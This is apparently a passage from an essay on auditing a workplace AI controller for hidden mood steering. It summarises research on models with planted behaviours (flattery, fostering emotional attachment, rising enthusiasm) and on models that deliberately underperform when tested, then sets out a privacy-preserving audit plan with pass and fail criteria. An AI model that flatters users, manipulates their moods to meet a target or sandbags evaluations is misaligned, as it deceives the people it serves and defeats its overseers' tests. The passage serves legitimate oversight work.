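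Of the 2026 successors, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing affect. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, three of which concern feelings: flattering the user, steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached, and becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. A tool that generated many text openings for the model to complete raised this to 58%, but on the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

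The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding by talking to the models, since both behaviours appear in ordinary replies. Rising enthusiasm was harder to identify. Summaries of test conversations described it plainly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. This error is worrying for an office audit because an assistant that becomes livelier as workers tire is steering their mood, as Muzak's programmers did with songs.

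AuditBench scored what the models wrote, not how anyone felt after reading it. It also used models with deliberately planted behaviours, so it can't show how well auditors would find mood steering that a model had picked up from a productivity target. An auditor of a workplace assistant needs to test both what it writes and how workers feel. To test the writing, the auditor can send the same request from imaginary workers who seem cheerful, anxious or exhausted, with a short queue and then a long one, and compare the assistant's tone. If it reassures anxious workers when the queue is short and adds to their worry when it is long, a holdout can then show whether this affects how real workers feel.

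Some systems may also behave differently when tested. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that deliberately underperformed in tests judged only one of five correctly at first, and two of five after being allowed to retrain them. Holdouts during normal work are useful partly because there is no separate test for the system to recognise.

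### Getting past the vendor

If a vendor refuses to hand over its code, logs or a copy of the controller, the employer can still run a holdout, which requires only an off switch and a way to ask people questions. For the input tests, the vendor could keep the copy on its own computers while the auditor supplies the altered data and receives the settings the controller chooses. Retraining needs much more cooperation, so the employer should write that cooperation into the contract before buying the system, when the vendor is most willing to agree.

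Outsiders can sometimes audit a system without its operator's cooperation. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension that reordered posts after the platform sent them but before users saw them, and 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience. Workers could similarly install an add-on that records when each message was sent and when it arrived, though they would need the employer's permission to run it on company computers.

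When a company cooperates, the auditor has to remain independent of it. In the Facebook study, Meta invited the participants and deactivated their accounts, but an outside research organisation ran the surveys. Allcott and colleagues report that the independent academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not stop them from publishing. Several of the other authors worked for Meta, so the separation was incomplete, but it was better than a vendor's assurance that it has checked its own product.

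### Measuring mood without exposing it

An audit for mood effects creates records of people's moods, which many workers don't want their employer to have. A company could use the audit as an excuse to start collecting these records. If workers' answers reached the controller, it would have a far better measure of their moods than it has had from cameras.

The simplest protection is for a third party to collect the answers on workers' own phones, under random codes. The employer gives the third party a schedule of which zones had the controller on and gets back only the final comparison, so neither the employer nor the vendor holds any individual answers. The third party deletes the list linking codes to people as soon as the audit is over.

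Group averages can also reveal one person's answer. Suppose a team of 20 has an average mood of 6.0, and a day later, after one person has left, the other 19 average 6.2. If the employer sees both averages and nobody else's answer has changed, it can calculate that the person who left scored 20 × 6.0 − 19 × 6.2 = 2.2. The third party should therefore publish each average once, at the end, rather than on a dashboard that updates daily.

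Each phone can also add noise. For a question such as "Did you feel tense today?", it could send the true answer half the time and a random yes or no the other half. If p is the true share of tense days, the share of yes answers will be

0.5p + 0.25

The auditor can work out p for the whole office, but nobody can be sure that a particular yes was true. Real differences appear at half their size, so the smallest difference the test can find roughly doubles. Someone who obtained all 40 of a worker's answers could average out much of the noise, so the method works best as an extra safeguard alongside the third party.

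Workers should be free not to answer. If only 70% answer, the limit for the ten-zone design rises from about 0.07 to 0.08, a small increase that is worth accepting for honest answers.

### An audit plan for the office controller

The company and the staff representatives jointly appoint an outside research institute, and the company pays it in advance. Neither side can block publication, and both receive the results on the same day. The audit takes twelve weeks.

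1. Before it starts, the institute publishes its questions, the groups it will examine and the results that would count as a failure. The vendor freezes the controller's policy, so that everyone is testing the same system, and gives the institute access to a copy, the logs and the reward code.
2. In weeks 1 to 8, the institute runs the ten-zone holdout, with each zone on for 20 days and off for 20. At a random time each afternoon, workers' phones ask how cheerful, tense and tired they feel, and at bedtime how exhausted they are. The controller has no part in timing or delivering these questions.
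3. In the same weeks, the institute alters the inputs of the copy and compares delivery times for critical, neutral and friendly messages.
4. In weeks 9 to 12, the institute estimates the mood path for the settings the controller uses most, and the vendor retrains ten copies under the institute's supervision, five of them without credit for mood.

Asking four questions instead of one makes a false alarm more likely, so the institute uses wider margins than usual, about 0.06 standard deviations either side of each estimate. It also needs a threshold below which it treats an effect as too small to matter. The company and the staff representatives might agree on 0.1 standard deviations, somewhat less than the benefit that messages brought hospital doctors after a bad week.

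The controller passes if the whole margin for every question lies between −0.1 and 0.1, no group named in advance shows clear harm, and the copies retrained without credit for mood behave much like the others. A finding of "no significant effect" is not enough to pass, because a short or careless test will produce that result for almost any system. If any margin crosses −0.1 or 0.1, the institute extends the holdout by another eight weeks.

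The company switches the controller off at once if exhaustion rises by more than 0.1 and the margin of error excludes zero, whatever the cause. It does the same if the vendor withholds the copy or the logs, since otherwise withholding them would be the easiest way to pass the audit.

The controller fails the audit for hidden mood steering if it clearly changes at least one of the feelings, copies retrained with no credit for mood largely drop the settings responsible, and the company never told workers that the system might act on their mood to raise output. Evidence that its choices depend on individual workers' moods makes the finding more serious, because it shows that the controller has been timing its actions to each person.

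For example, suppose workers' tension is 0.12 standard deviations higher when the controller is on, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.18, and brisk music accounts for most of the rise. Copies of the controller with the original reward play brisk music on 80% of afternoons. Copies that get no credit for effects through mood play it on 15%, even when auditors use the lowest plausible estimate of those effects. The office has posted a notice that the music is there to cover chatter. This system fails the audit, even if its designers never mentioned mood and the office is closing 600 more cases a day.
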